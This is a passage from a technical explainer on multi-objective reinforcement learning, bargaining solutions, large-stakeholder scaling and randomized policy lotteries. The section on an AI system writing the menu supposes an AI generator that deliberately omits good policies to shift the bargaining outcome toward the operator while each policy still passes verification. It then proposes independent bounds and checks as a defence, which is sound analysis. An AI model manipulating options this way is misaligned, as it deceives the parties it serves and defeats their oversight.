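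**Independent generators** can reveal policies that the others missed. Röpke and colleagues compared several learners by the distance from each learner's menu to the farthest Pareto-optimal policy it had missed. Smaller distances are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Learner | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
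| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

No learner was best on all three tasks. Generators are a useful check on each other only if they work differently. GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning both rely on weighted sums, so both missed unsupported policies in Deep Sea Treasure, and comparing their results would not have revealed the missing policies.

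The comparison also can't detect a policy that every learner missed, because Röpke and colleagues estimated the true frontiers by combining everything the learners found. Kim and colleagues' percentages, which compare each menu with a pool of policies trained beforehand, have the same limitation. If that pool contained only Fast and Careful, a menu of those two would score 100%.

**A proof** that no policy exceeds a bound holds regardless of which policies a learner found. In the delivery example, two proofs and the three policies are enough to establish the whole frontier. One proof shows that no policy scores above 5 with weights of (0.5, 0.5), and the other shows that none scores above 4.5 with weights of (0.25, 0.75). Such a proof must cover every policy in the model, which is hard when the model is too large to list, so a looser bound proven from a simplified model is often the realistic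 aim.

### Behaviours that the scores do not distinguish

A menu can contain every Pareto-optimal value vector and still leave out something the parties care about. Suppose one version of Balanced gives the residents 4 points every day, and another gives them 8 on half the days and 0 on the others. Both average 4, so a search for value vectors may keep either and discard the other. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto-optimality to the whole distribution of rewards, which distinguishes the two versions.

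Other differences don't show up in rewards at all. Two policies might produce the same noise and delivery times while sending the vehicles down different streets. This difference matters if the scores leave out something residents care about, and residents may discover their objection only when they see the route.

None of the tests for missing value vectors can detect this. An analyst can instead choose a feature, such as the share of trips that pass a school, and search for its highest and lowest values among policies that lower each party's score by at most 0.1 points. If the share can vary from 5% to 60%, the parties have a choice that their scores do not reflect. They can then add policies with high and low shares to the menu, or add a score for the feature and repeat the search. The test covers only features that someone thought to measure.

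### When an AI system writes the menu

Agenda control is political scientists' term for the power to decide which options reach a vote. Whoever generates the candidate policies has this power over the parties, even if the parties all vote freely and apply their bargaining rule correctly. In ARIA's design, machine-learning components propose the policies and produce the safety guarantees. Checking those guarantees would not reveal that a component had left out a good policy.

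In the delivery example, a generator that favours the operator can leave out Careful. Under the egalitarian rule, this raises the operator's gain from 4.5 to 6 and lowers the residents' gain to 4. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it also lowers the residents' apparent best possible gain from 6 to 4, and their actual gain falls from 3.75 to 2.86. Removing an unselected option does not change the Nash solution, but the generator can still move that solution to (8, 2) by offering only Fast and a policy that scores (8, 2). Both policies are Pareto-optimal, so checking each one for Pareto-optimality would not reveal the problem.

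Learned menus often have accidental gaps, as the abandoned weightings in Bonin and colleagues' experiments show. Those experiments used simulated robots, not AI systems that draft options for a negotiation. A deliberate gap could be harder to notice. For example, leaving out Careful lowers expected utility by only 4% but raises the operator's gain under the egalitarian solution by a third.

If the parties don't trust the generator, they therefore need an independent upper bound on how well any policy could score. If the generator presents Fast and Careful as a complete menu, the parties can require a proof that no policy scores above 3.75 with weights of (0.375, 0.625). No such proof exists, because Balanced scores 4.75. If a proof is too hard to produce, the parties can compute their own upper bound from a relaxed model that the generator did not write. Each party can also train a policy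 only for itself, which would have revealed Careful, and submit it to the same verifier as the others. The parties should choose the probing weights themselves, since a generator given the weights in advance can produce policies that score well only at those weights.

If the verifier has verified every policy on a menu and the world model is correct, each policy respects the limits even if the menu is incomplete. Leaving out Balanced doesn't change whether Fast or Careful respects a limit. A lottery between Fast and Careful also respects any limit that both satisfy, if the limit applies to an average or a probability. Verified policies may be enough for a system that mainly has to avoid disasters.

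Even on this reply, verification protects neither the efficiency of the outcome nor the division of its benefits. The reply also depends on the parties accepting something on the menu. Suppose the operator insists on a gain of at least 5 and the residents on at least 3.5. Balanced, which is missing from the menu, satisfies both. No lottery between Fast and Careful does, because the residents get at most 3 when the operator gets 5. The parties could then see a correct proof that the menu contains no acceptable lottery and give up, even though an acceptable deal was available. They would fall back to the disagreement point, where the vehicles stay in the depot, and that might not be safe either if the vehicles were carrying medicine.

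## Working with very many stakeholders

Pareto comparison removes most of a long list of candidate policies when there are two or three parties, but almost none when there are many. Suppose each party's scores are random and independent of the others'. Each party then prefers policy A to policy B with probability 1/2, so the probability that A dominates B, or beats it for all $n$ parties, is $2^{-n}$. With 20 parties, that is about one in a million.

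### How many policies survive

Let $E_n(N)$ be the expected number of undominated policies among $N$ random ones. To compute it, rank the policies by the last party's score, best first. Only the $u-1$ policies above it can dominate the policy in place $u$, so it survives if it is undominated among the top $u$ in the eyes of the other $n-1$ parties. This gives

$$E_n(N) = \sum_{u=1}^{N} \frac{E_{n-1}(u)}{u}, \qquad E_1(N) = 1$$

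Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, list this recursion among the known formulas, along with an explicit sum that is equivalent to

$$E_n(N) = \sum_{u=1}^{N} \binom{N}{u} \frac{(-1)^{u-1}}{u^{\,n-1}}$$

They use the recursion for computation, because the alternating signs in the sum cause large rounding errors.

| Parties | Undominated among 1,000 | Undominated among 1 million |
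|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 29 | 104 |
| 5 | 157 | 1,880 |
| 10 | 765 | 103,000 |
| 20 | 999 | 895,000 |

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, find that dominated options disappear at about $2\log_2 N$ parties, where $N$ is the number of options. For a million policies that is 40 parties, at which point the expected number of dominated policies is below one.

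The share of solutions that are Pareto-optimal also grows with the number of objectives in problems with more structure. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated problems with ten yes-or-no decisions, in which each objective averages random contributions from the decisions. Fewer than 5% of the 1,024 possible solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

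### Why real parties are easier

Real parties often want similar things, and agreement makes dominance far more likely. Suppose each party's score is the sum of a shared part and a private part that varies just as much. Let $C$ be A's advantage over B in the shared part and $P_i$ its advantage in party $i$'s private part. A beats B for everyone if every $P_i$ is above $-C$. The numbers $-C, P_1, \dots, P_n$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so $-C$ is the lowest with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 20 parties, that is 1 in 21, compared with about one in a million if the parties' scores were independent. Opposed interests make dominance less likely.

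Parties may also care about the same few features. If every resident's score is a weighted sum of noise, delay and safety, the achievable value vectors and their frontier have at most three dimensions, even with a million residents. In general, $k$ features give at most $k$ dimensions. Suppose each feature is written so that more is better, and nobody's weights are negative. Then a list that approximates the frontier of the features to within 10% is also accurate to within 10% for every resident. The grid used to build the list grows with the number of features instead of the number of parties.

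Some parties' preferences do not affect which policies are Pareto-optimal. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) proves that adding a third objective leaves the Pareto set unchanged if it is a non-decreasing function of the first two. But even when the parties care about only a few features, few policies may be dominated. If one party wants the vehicles to go faster, another wants them to go slower, and neither cares about anything else, every speed is Pareto-optimal.

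### Grouping parties and reducing dimensions

The delivery example already groups the residents by giving them one shared score. If the district has 20 residents with identical gains and each bargains as a separate party, the Nash solution maximizes $x\,y^{20}$ instead of $xy$, and moves from (6, 4) to about (0.86, 5.71). The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not change, because copying a party affects neither the smallest gain nor the smallest share. Parties who use the Nash rule therefore have to agree on how much weight a group carries, for example through an exponent on its gain.

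Software can also do the grouping. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn a map from many rewards to a few during training. They prove that the resulting policies stay Pareto-optimal for the original parties if the map is affine (a matrix product plus a constant) and its matrix has only positive entries. Any weighted sum of the reduced rewards is then a weighted sum of the original ones with positive weights. Principal component analysis, a standard data-compression method, can give some parties negative weights, so a planner that maximizes a component may work against them. Park and Sung report that their method outperformed existing online methods, including on a task with 16 objectives.

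Averaging scores within groups prevents the planner from reaching every trade-off, and Pareto-optimality does not protect individuals inside a group. Suppose one policy gives each of ten residents 5 points, and another gives nine of them 6 points and the tenth nothing. Both policies are Pareto-optimal, but a planner that compares only the averages will choose the second, which averages 5.4.

### Small portfolios of policies

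Instead of shrinking the set of parties, the analyst can shrink the set of welfare functions under consideration. The family that Kim and colleagues cover consists of the **generalized $p$-means**. For positive scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$M_p(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which the Nash solution maximizes, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ it becomes the smallest score. The aim is a **portfolio** in which, for every $p$, some policy achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible welfare.

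1. Start at $p_0 = -\ln n / \ln(1/\alpha)$. Below this value the $p$-mean is so close to the minimum that one optimal policy is good enough for the rest of the range.
2. Find the best policy for the current $p$ and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search by repeated halving for a larger $p$ up to which this policy is still within the factor $\alpha$. The $p$-mean of a fixed policy never falls as $p$ rises. If the policy's welfare at $a$ is at least $\alpha$ times the best possible at $b$, it is therefore good enough everywhere between them.
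4. Repeat from the new $p$ until the search reaches 1.

The best achievable welfare rises by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ with each new policy except possibly the last. It can rise by a factor of at most $\kappa$ in total, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible reward. The portfolio therefore has at most about $2\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$ policies, however many parties there are. With $\kappa = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the bound is 89.

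Actual portfolios were much smaller. Besides the disaster-relief simulation, Kim and colleagues tested a taxi that serves four routes and a health programme in India, where staff can phone only some of the enrolled mothers each week. The table gives the lowest share of the best available welfare across the values of $p$ they checked.

| Setting | Policies | Method with guarantee | Optimizations it needed | Heuristic | Random values of $p$ |
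|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 3 | 93.7% | 19 | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Health calls | 2 | 98.2% | 7 | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Health calls | 7 | 100% | 69 | 99.0% | 95.3% |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% | 44 | 92% | 65% |
| Taxi | 10 | 99% | 144 | 92% | 65% |

The heuristic needs only one optimization per policy. One taxi portfolio that should have reached 90% reached only 87%, probably because learning did not find the best policy for every $p$.

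A portfolio is small because the $p$-means treat all parties alike. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) show that, for a family of cost objectives running from the sum to the maximum, the number of solutions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties. Their bound for covering every possible weighting of the parties grows exponentially, and they prove that this is unavoidable in general. A short portfolio may therefore not be enough when parties disagree about whose interests count for more. The $p$-means also require scores in comparable units, except at $p = 0$.

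### Sampling the parties' limits

When a million people each set a limit, the program can enforce the limits of a random sample. The **scenario approach** calculates how large the sample must be. Let $d$ be the number of free variables in the policy, $\varepsilon$ the share of parties whose limits the result may break, and $\beta$ the probability that the sample is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives the sufficient size as

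$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\Big)$$

A lottery over 11 policies has 10 free probabilities, so $d = 10$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives a sample size of 953 people, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

The formula is a convenient simplification of a sharper result. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) states the original condition, which Campi and Garatti proved in 2008:

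$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

With the same numbers, 643 people are enough. The guarantee holds for any distribution of limits, but the analyst must draw the people independently and at random. According to *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025), the constraints must also be convex and the optimum unique, if necessary through a tie-breaking rule. Limits on average scores are convex because they are linear in the occupancy measure, but restricting the choice to deterministic policies makes the problem nonconvex.

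The definition of $\varepsilon$ means the parties give up the assurance that the policy will respect everyone's limits. In a city of a million people, the policy may break the limits of up to 50,000, and the guarantee does not identify who they are.

The required sample also grows with the number of free variables in the policy program. The occupancy program for 20 states, three actions and 50 steps has 2,000 free variables once the flow constraints are imposed, which raises the sample to 80,553 people. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) derives an alternative bound that, in its example, requires fewer samples when there are at least 573 variables, but that bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

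Shared features help more. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) states the condition in terms of support scenarios, the sampled limits whose removal would change the solution. If all the limits concern the same three features, at most three limits can be support scenarios, so 3 replaces $d$ in the formula and 673 people are enough even for the large program.

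### Voting by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing scores between parties by using each party's ranking of the policies. A policy's rank is the fraction of the occupancy polytope's volume that the party likes less than that policy. Multiplying a party's rewards by ten or adding a constant to them does not change this rank.

The most egalitarian of these rules, **max-quantile**, selects the policy whose lowest rank among the stakeholders is as high as possible. In the two-state machine example, the polytope is a line segment from always waiting to always serving. The rule selects the midpoint, which each party prefers to half of the alternatives. The midpoint is also the Nash solution.

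However many parties there are, some policy gives each of them a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37%. Grünbaum's theorem on cutting convex bodies with planes shows that the polytope's centre of mass is one such policy. To find the highest rank that one policy can give every party, the program picks a rank and estimates the score each party needs to reach it. It then uses a linear program to check whether one policy can reach all these scores, and repeats this with a higher rank if so and a lower rank if not.

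Familiar voting rules are harder to compute. Under approval voting, a party approves every policy whose rank meets a threshold. Finding the policy with the most approvals is easy for thresholds up to $1/e$, given a routine for computing volumes, but NP-hard above 7/8. The complexity of Borda count, which adds up the ranks, is still unknown. Alamdari and colleagues compute both rules in practice with mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables.

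They tested the rules on a 243-state model of an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at each step. The parties attached penalties of very different sizes to incidents. Estimating the ranks from 500,000 random policies took under two hours, and applying each rule then took under ten minutes. The table shows the results with one party per warehouse, after rescaling each party's score to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means perfect equality.

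| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Sum of scores | 0.439 | 0.050 |

The last two rules used the original penalties, so their poor results are mostly due to the mismatched units. The experiment did not include the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which also avoid this problem.

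Volume has its own weakness, because it depends on how the analyst writes the model. If the two-state machine has two "wait" buttons that do the same thing, the line segment becomes a triangle in which most policies wait a lot, so B's rank for a given waiting share $y$ falls from $y$ to $y^2$. Max-quantile then selects $y = 0.71$ instead of 0.5, and A's score drops from 0.25 to 0.15, although nothing about the world has changed. The ranks also ignore the disagreement point, so the parties should add a constraint that nobody's gain is negative. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of parties, states and actions will require better algorithms.

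### Do sampling and grouping hide minorities?

A sample of 953 people will almost certainly include someone from a group that makes up 1% of the population, but it has a 39% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1%. The permitted violations can also fall entirely on one group. If 2% of residents use wheelchairs, a policy can violate the limits of every wheelchair user and still satisfy $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

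One advantage of sampling over voting is that the majority can't outvote a sampled limit. One wheelchair user in the sample is enough to enforce a limit that all wheelchair users share. The analyst can make this reliable by drawing a separate sample of 953 people from each group, which caps violations at 5% within every group. With 20 groups, this takes 19,060 people and protects only the groups listed.

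The choice of groups matters just as much when the analyst combines scores. Gupta and colleagues mapped "medical deserts", areas with poor access to pharmacies. In Mississippi, Black-majority areas make up 35% of all areas but 61% of the deserts, a gap that a statewide average distance would not reveal. Scoring a group by its worst-off member instead of its average would have protected the tenth resident in the earlier example, and the program would stay linear. But one person with extreme or misreported preferences could then keep the whole group's score low.

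Volume-based voting gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Alamdari and colleagues do this with the proportional veto core, which applies a blocking rule like that of Dong and colleagues to shares of volume. A group with 1% of the stakeholders can block only the policies it ranks in its bottom 1%, so it has little protection against policies that are bad for it but rank above that. Max-quantile protects small groups better because its 37% floor applies to every party.

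None of these replies is adequate for a limit that must hold for everyone, such as a cap on each resident's risk of injury. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller does not solve this, because even a sample of about 47,600 people would allow violations for one person in a thousand. The parties can instead use a sample to find a policy and then check it against everyone's limits, which usually takes much less computation than searching with all of them. If the policy breaks someone's limit, the program adds that limit and solves again. With finitely many people, this must end with either a policy that respects every limit or proof that none exists.

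## Choosing a lottery over policies

Many of the bargaining solutions computed so far are lotteries over policies. Allowing lotteries makes the set of achievable value vectors convex. In the delivery example, the egalitarian lottery chooses Balanced 75% of the time and Careful 25% of the time, which raises the worse-off side's average score from 4 to 4.5.

With several parties, randomizing can reach Pareto-optimal value vectors that no deterministic policy reaches, as an example in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows. Randomizing never raises the best score when there is only one reward.

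Randomness in the environment can take the place of an explicit lottery. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that if no single state has a positive probability of occurring, deterministic policies produce a convex set of expected payoffs. For example, a vehicle could choose its route by the last digits of the exact time at which its first parcel arrived. This works as a lottery, but the parties may find it harder to check than a coin toss.

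### How many policies a lottery needs

The multiplicative-weights method can return a lottery over thousands of policies, but the parties rarely need that many. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) uses Carathéodory's theorem, under which any mixture of points in $n$ dimensions equals a mixture of at most $n+1$ of them. For $n$ parties, a mixture of at most $n+1$ of the lottery's policies can therefore reproduce its average scores.

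To shorten a lottery that gives policy $\pi_k$ probability $p_k$, a program looks for numbers $c_k$, not all zero, that satisfy

$$\sum_k c_k = 0, \qquad \sum_k c_k\, V(\pi_k) = 0$$

These are $n+1$ linear equations, so a nonzero solution exists whenever the lottery has more than $n+1$ policies. Replacing each $p_k$ with $p_k - t\,c_k$ changes neither the total probability nor any party's average. The program increases $t$ until some probability reaches zero, drops that policy, and repeats.

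If $n$ parties only want to do at least as well as before, $n$ policies are enough. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) also uses this result. The program can raise everyone's score equally until it reaches the edge of the achievable set, where the flat faces have at most $n-1$ dimensions. Ten parties therefore need at most ten policies. Using fewer policies also saves work later if someone has to verify each one separately.

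### Carrying out the lottery

The simplest way to use a lottery is to draw one policy at the start and follow it throughout, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) does. The parties can inspect the chosen policy, but one side may be stuck with a bad result. Under the egalitarian lottery, the operator gets 6 points with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the parties redraw every day for 100 days, the standard deviation of the operator's daily average falls to 0.26.

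The system can instead randomize at each step, so that a run's outcome doesn't depend on a single draw. But Luo and Pappas's formula for mixed policies shows that reusing the lottery's probabilities at each step won't generally give the same averages. In the two-state machine, a fair draw at the start between always serving and always waiting gives A 1/4 and B 1/2 on average. Tossing a fair coin at every visit to state 1 gives each party 1/3. To match the lottery's averages, the machine must serve with probability 1/3 at each visit.

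A third method, from Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, lets the user specify a convex set of acceptable value vectors and guarantees that the policy's average totals fall inside it. For $d$ scores, the program finds $d+1$ deterministic reference policies whose value vectors surround a point in this set. With two scores, these vectors form a triangle. During the run, the program stores a target for the remaining steps, updates it after every action and every change of state, and uses the reference policies to keep each new target achievable.

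Suppose there is only one score and the target is 5. One route can still lead to an average between 6 and 10, and another to an average between 0 and 4. The program can take the first route with a new target of 6 and the second with a new target of 4, each with probability 1/2, so the average stays at 5.

The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and the work at each step does not grow with the number of states. The model must never return to an earlier state, which an analyst can ensure by including the time in the state. Dima and colleagues have not proven a bound on the time needed to find the reference policies, but in their experiments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of scores.

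The program can consider almost any action, as long as it can balance that action with others. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety, for example by favouring actions close to a trusted default policy or avoiding states from which a failure could make events very unpredictable. ARIA's call cites their work as one possible way to implement a bargaining solution. But a bargaining solution normally lies on the frontier, where the program has almost no such freedom because every action must be optimal for the weights that support that point. Parties who want the extra safety must accept a target slightly inside the frontier. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a single run can end far from the target.

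### Why the parties need public randomness

An operator that runs the draw in private can repeat it until it gets a convenient result. Drawing up to three times, for example, raises its chance of avoiding Careful from 75% to 98%. The residents would see only the final result, which would look plausible.

A beacon is a public service that publishes signed, timestamped random numbers. The simplest version is one trusted machine, but *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that its owner, or anyone who breaks into it, can influence or predict the numbers. drand, which davidad named as the beacon for the bargaining solver, divides this power among many participants. As drand's *Cryptography* explains, each participant holds a share of a secret key that nobody knows in full. In each round, the participants use their shares to sign a message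 containing the round number. Any group of at least $t$ can combine its partial signatures into a full one, and a hash of the full signature is the random number. Each message has only one valid signature, so nobody can choose among several. A group of fewer than $t$ participants can neither predict nor bias the number, and anyone can check it with a public key.

The parties can then hold the draw as follows.

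1. Publish the policies in a fixed order, with their probabilities.
2. Name a future round of the beacon.
3. When the number appears, convert it to a fraction between 0 and 1. In the egalitarian lottery, a fraction below 0.75 selects Balanced and any other selects Careful.

The first two steps must come before anyone can know the number. If $t$ participants in drand colluded, they could calculate future numbers and propose a round that suited them.

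Combining independent sources reduces this risk. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a beacon built from measurements of entangled photons, which can be certified as unpredictable without trusting a detailed model of the equipment. The US standards institute NIST runs the experiment. The University of Colorado processes the data and commits in advance to using drand's next number as a seed. Both keep public logs that include fingerprints of each other's entries, so neither can change its own log unnoticed. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) also describes beacons that do not depend on an honest operator.

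A public draw works better for a single choice at the start than for randomizing at every step. If the vehicle based every random choice on a number published that morning, a thief could predict its route. The operator could instead reveal the numbers afterwards, but the parties would then need proof that it had set them beforehand.

### Finding an acceptable lottery from yes-or-no answers

So far the computer has known every party's scores. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, a project that ARIA supported, assume that it knows none of them. There are $n$ parties and $m$ options, which here would be policies. Party $i$ has a hidden utility $u_i(s_j)$ for each option $s_j$ and a hidden minimum $\tau_i$. The computer can propose a lottery $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ to any party, which accepts exactly when

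$$\sum_j x_j\, u_i(s_j) \ge \tau_i$$

The aim is to find a lottery that everyone accepts, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In the three-party example, no option is acceptable to all three parties, but all three accept the lottery with probabilities (0.25, 0.60, 0.15).

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
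| Party 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Party 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

To learn which lotteries a party accepts, the computer first asks the party about each option alone. If the party accepts every option or rejects every option, it gives the same answer for every lottery. Otherwise, the computer mixes a rejected option with an accepted one and uses binary search to find the probability at which the party's answer changes. Because the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lotteries is flat, $m-1$ such searches determine the whole boundary.

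For example, party 3 rejects options 1 and 2 and accepts option 3. Both searches find that it switches from rejecting to accepting when the probability of option 3 reaches 1/8, so it accepts exactly the lotteries with $x_3 \ge 1/8$.

Halving alone would never find 1/8 exactly, so Choo and colleagues assume that all utilities and minimums are multiples of some $\varepsilon$, here 0.1. Each turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most $1/\varepsilon$. Any two different fractions of this kind are at least $\varepsilon^2$ apart, so an interval shorter than half of that contains only one candidate. Narrowing the interval that far takes eight questions per search in the example, or 19 for party 3's whole boundary. Without a limit on precision, no finite number of yes-or-no answers would always be enough to find a turning point exactly.

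The adaptive algorithm learns a boundary only after a party objects. Learning everyone's boundary first and then solving a linear program would take 57 questions in the example. The algorithm proposes the lottery that satisfies all the boundaries learned so far and gives option 1 the highest possible probability, then option 2, and so on.

The algorithm starts with option 1 alone, which party 1 accepts and party 2 rejects. After learning party 2's boundary, it proposes (0.375, 0.625, 0), which party 3 rejects. After learning party 3's boundary, it proposes about (0.297, 0.578, 0.125), which every party accepts. This takes 43 questions, and the algorithm never learns party 1's boundary.

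**The randomized algorithm.** When an acceptable lottery exists, the boundaries of at most $m-1$ parties determine which lottery the tie-breaking rule selects. The algorithm searches for such a group. In each round, it makes $16(m-1)^2$ random draws of parties, learns the boundaries of those drawn, and presents the resulting proposal to all parties. It then doubles the weight of every party that objects, making that party more likely to be drawn in the next round. Whenever a proposal fails, at least one member of the group objects, so the group's weights grow quickly.

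The table gives the number of questions up to a constant factor, with $k$ as the smaller of $n$ and $m$.

| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Learn every boundary | $nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Adaptive, worst case | $n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Randomized, on average | $nm\log n + \min(n,\, m^3\log n)\; m\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Any method that is always correct, at least | $(n-k) + (k-1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

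The lower bound grows with $n$ because a party that nobody has asked might reject everything. The logarithm appears because each answer can at best halve the number of possible solutions. Choo and colleagues also prove that even a single party may have to answer a number of questions proportional to $m$.

For a million parties and three options, the proof implies at most about 95 rounds on average, so the randomized algorithm learns the boundaries of only about 6,000 parties. But it may ask each party to judge about 95 proposals, while learning everyone's boundary takes only 19 questions each at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Real runs may need far fewer rounds, but the bound does not guarantee fewer total questions here. A good initial guess could help more, since confirming a lottery that everyone accepts takes only one question per party.

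If no lottery satisfies everyone, then by Helly's theorem some group of at most $m$ parties has incompatible demands. The computer can prove that no lottery works by finding such a group from the boundaries it has learned, without asking more questions.

Suppose party 3's minimum in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Any two parties can still agree, but no lottery meets all three minimums. If the parties have weights of 5, 3 and 4, the three options have weighted scores of 6.4, 6.8 and 6.5, so no lottery can score above 6.8. A lottery that met all three minimums would have to score at least 7.1. The parties must therefore change the options or their demands, and a policy missing from the menu might still satisfy them all.

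The algorithms find an acceptable lottery, which may not be the one a bargaining rule would select. If each party's minimum is its disagreement score, learning a party's boundary determines that party's gains, but in unknown units. Party 3's gain, for example, is proportional to $8x_3 - 1$. This holds for any party that would gain from one option and lose from another. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on units, so a computer that learned all the boundaries could compute either one. Computing the egalitarian solution would require more information.

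Choo and colleagues also assume that the parties answer honestly and consistently. If party 3 claimed a minimum of 0.4 when its true minimum was 0.3, no lottery would meet every party's stated minimum and the deal would fail.

Maximizing the number of parties who accept a lottery is no easier. Choo and colleagues prove this is NP-hard even when the computer knows all the utilities and each is 0 or 1. They show that a method for solving it could also find $\kappa$ people in a network who all know each other, which is a known NP-hard problem. Each person becomes an option, and the parties' demands are set so that a lottery gets enough acceptances only if it gives probability $1/\kappa$ to each member of such a group.

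### Limits before and after the draw

The most serious objection to lotteries is that a lottery can meet a safety limit overall and still select a policy that exceeds it. Suppose a lottery has a 1-in-3 chance of selecting a policy with a 3% probability of harm, and otherwise selects a harmless one. The overall probability of harm is 1%, so the lottery meets a 1% limit. But if the draw selects the risky policy, the parties will knowingly run a system at three times the limit.

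If the limit applies before the draw, the lottery meets it. Choo and colleagues have this reading in mind when they describe sending 90% of traffic to a high-performance but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. One argument for this reading is that a resident who faces a 1% risk has no obvious reason to care whether the chance comes from a beacon or from the traffic, since every policy's outcome depends partly on luck.

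The parties see the result of the draw while they can still stop, which isn't true of other luck. The draw can also expose everyone to the same bad luck. If the policy affects 10,000 people, the lottery harms about 300 of them with probability 1/3 and nobody otherwise, while a single policy with a 1% risk might harm about 100 every time. The averages are the same, but a hospital that can treat 100 people may not be able to treat 300. If a limit is meant to prevent disasters, it therefore makes more sense to apply it after the draw, so that every policy in the lottery has to pass.

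Algorithms that learn policies under constraints can run into the same problem. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) calls it "error cancellation". A mixture comes close to meeting the constraints on average while its individual policies break different ones. The proposed remedy is to replace the amount by which a policy $\pi$ exceeds a limit, $c(\pi) - b$, with

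$$\max\big(0,\; c(\pi) - b\big)$$

so that a very safe policy earns no credit to offset a dangerous one. In the example, the average excess is then 2/3 of a percentage point instead of zero. It can be zero only if every policy with a positive probability meets the limit. Another approach is to use a learning method whose final policy converges, so that no mixture is needed. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* bounds how far such a policy can exceed each limit, even when there are several.

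With a finite menu, the parties can delete every policy that fails and compute the lottery from the rest, though this can change the bargaining outcome. Suppose Fast has a 3% collision probability and the other two policies have none. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery picks Fast 6.25% of the time, so the average collision probability is about 0.19%, well within a 1% limit. If every policy must pass individually, Fast is deleted and the solution moves from (6.25, 3.75) to (4.5, 4.5). The operator loses 1.75 points, mostly because its best possible gain has fallen from 10 to 6.

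The stricter rule also has a loophole. Someone could rewrite the lottery as a single policy that tosses a coin in its first step, and that policy would pass with the same 0.19%. The parties should therefore apply the limit to each result of the system's own random choices. If they have no finite menu and must search all deterministic policies, doing so can make the problem NP-hard. A less demanding compromise is to keep the 1% limit on the average and add a looser cap, such as 2%, on each policy.

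### When the loser rejects the draw

A party that accepted the lottery may no longer want the deal once it has lost. If the draw selects Careful, the operator gets 0, the same as with no agreement, so it loses nothing by walking away. If a rejection led to a new draw, the operator could keep rejecting until Balanced came up, making the scores (6, 4) instead of (4.5, 4.5). The residents prefer Careful, so they could likewise reject Balanced, and the parties might never settle on a policy.

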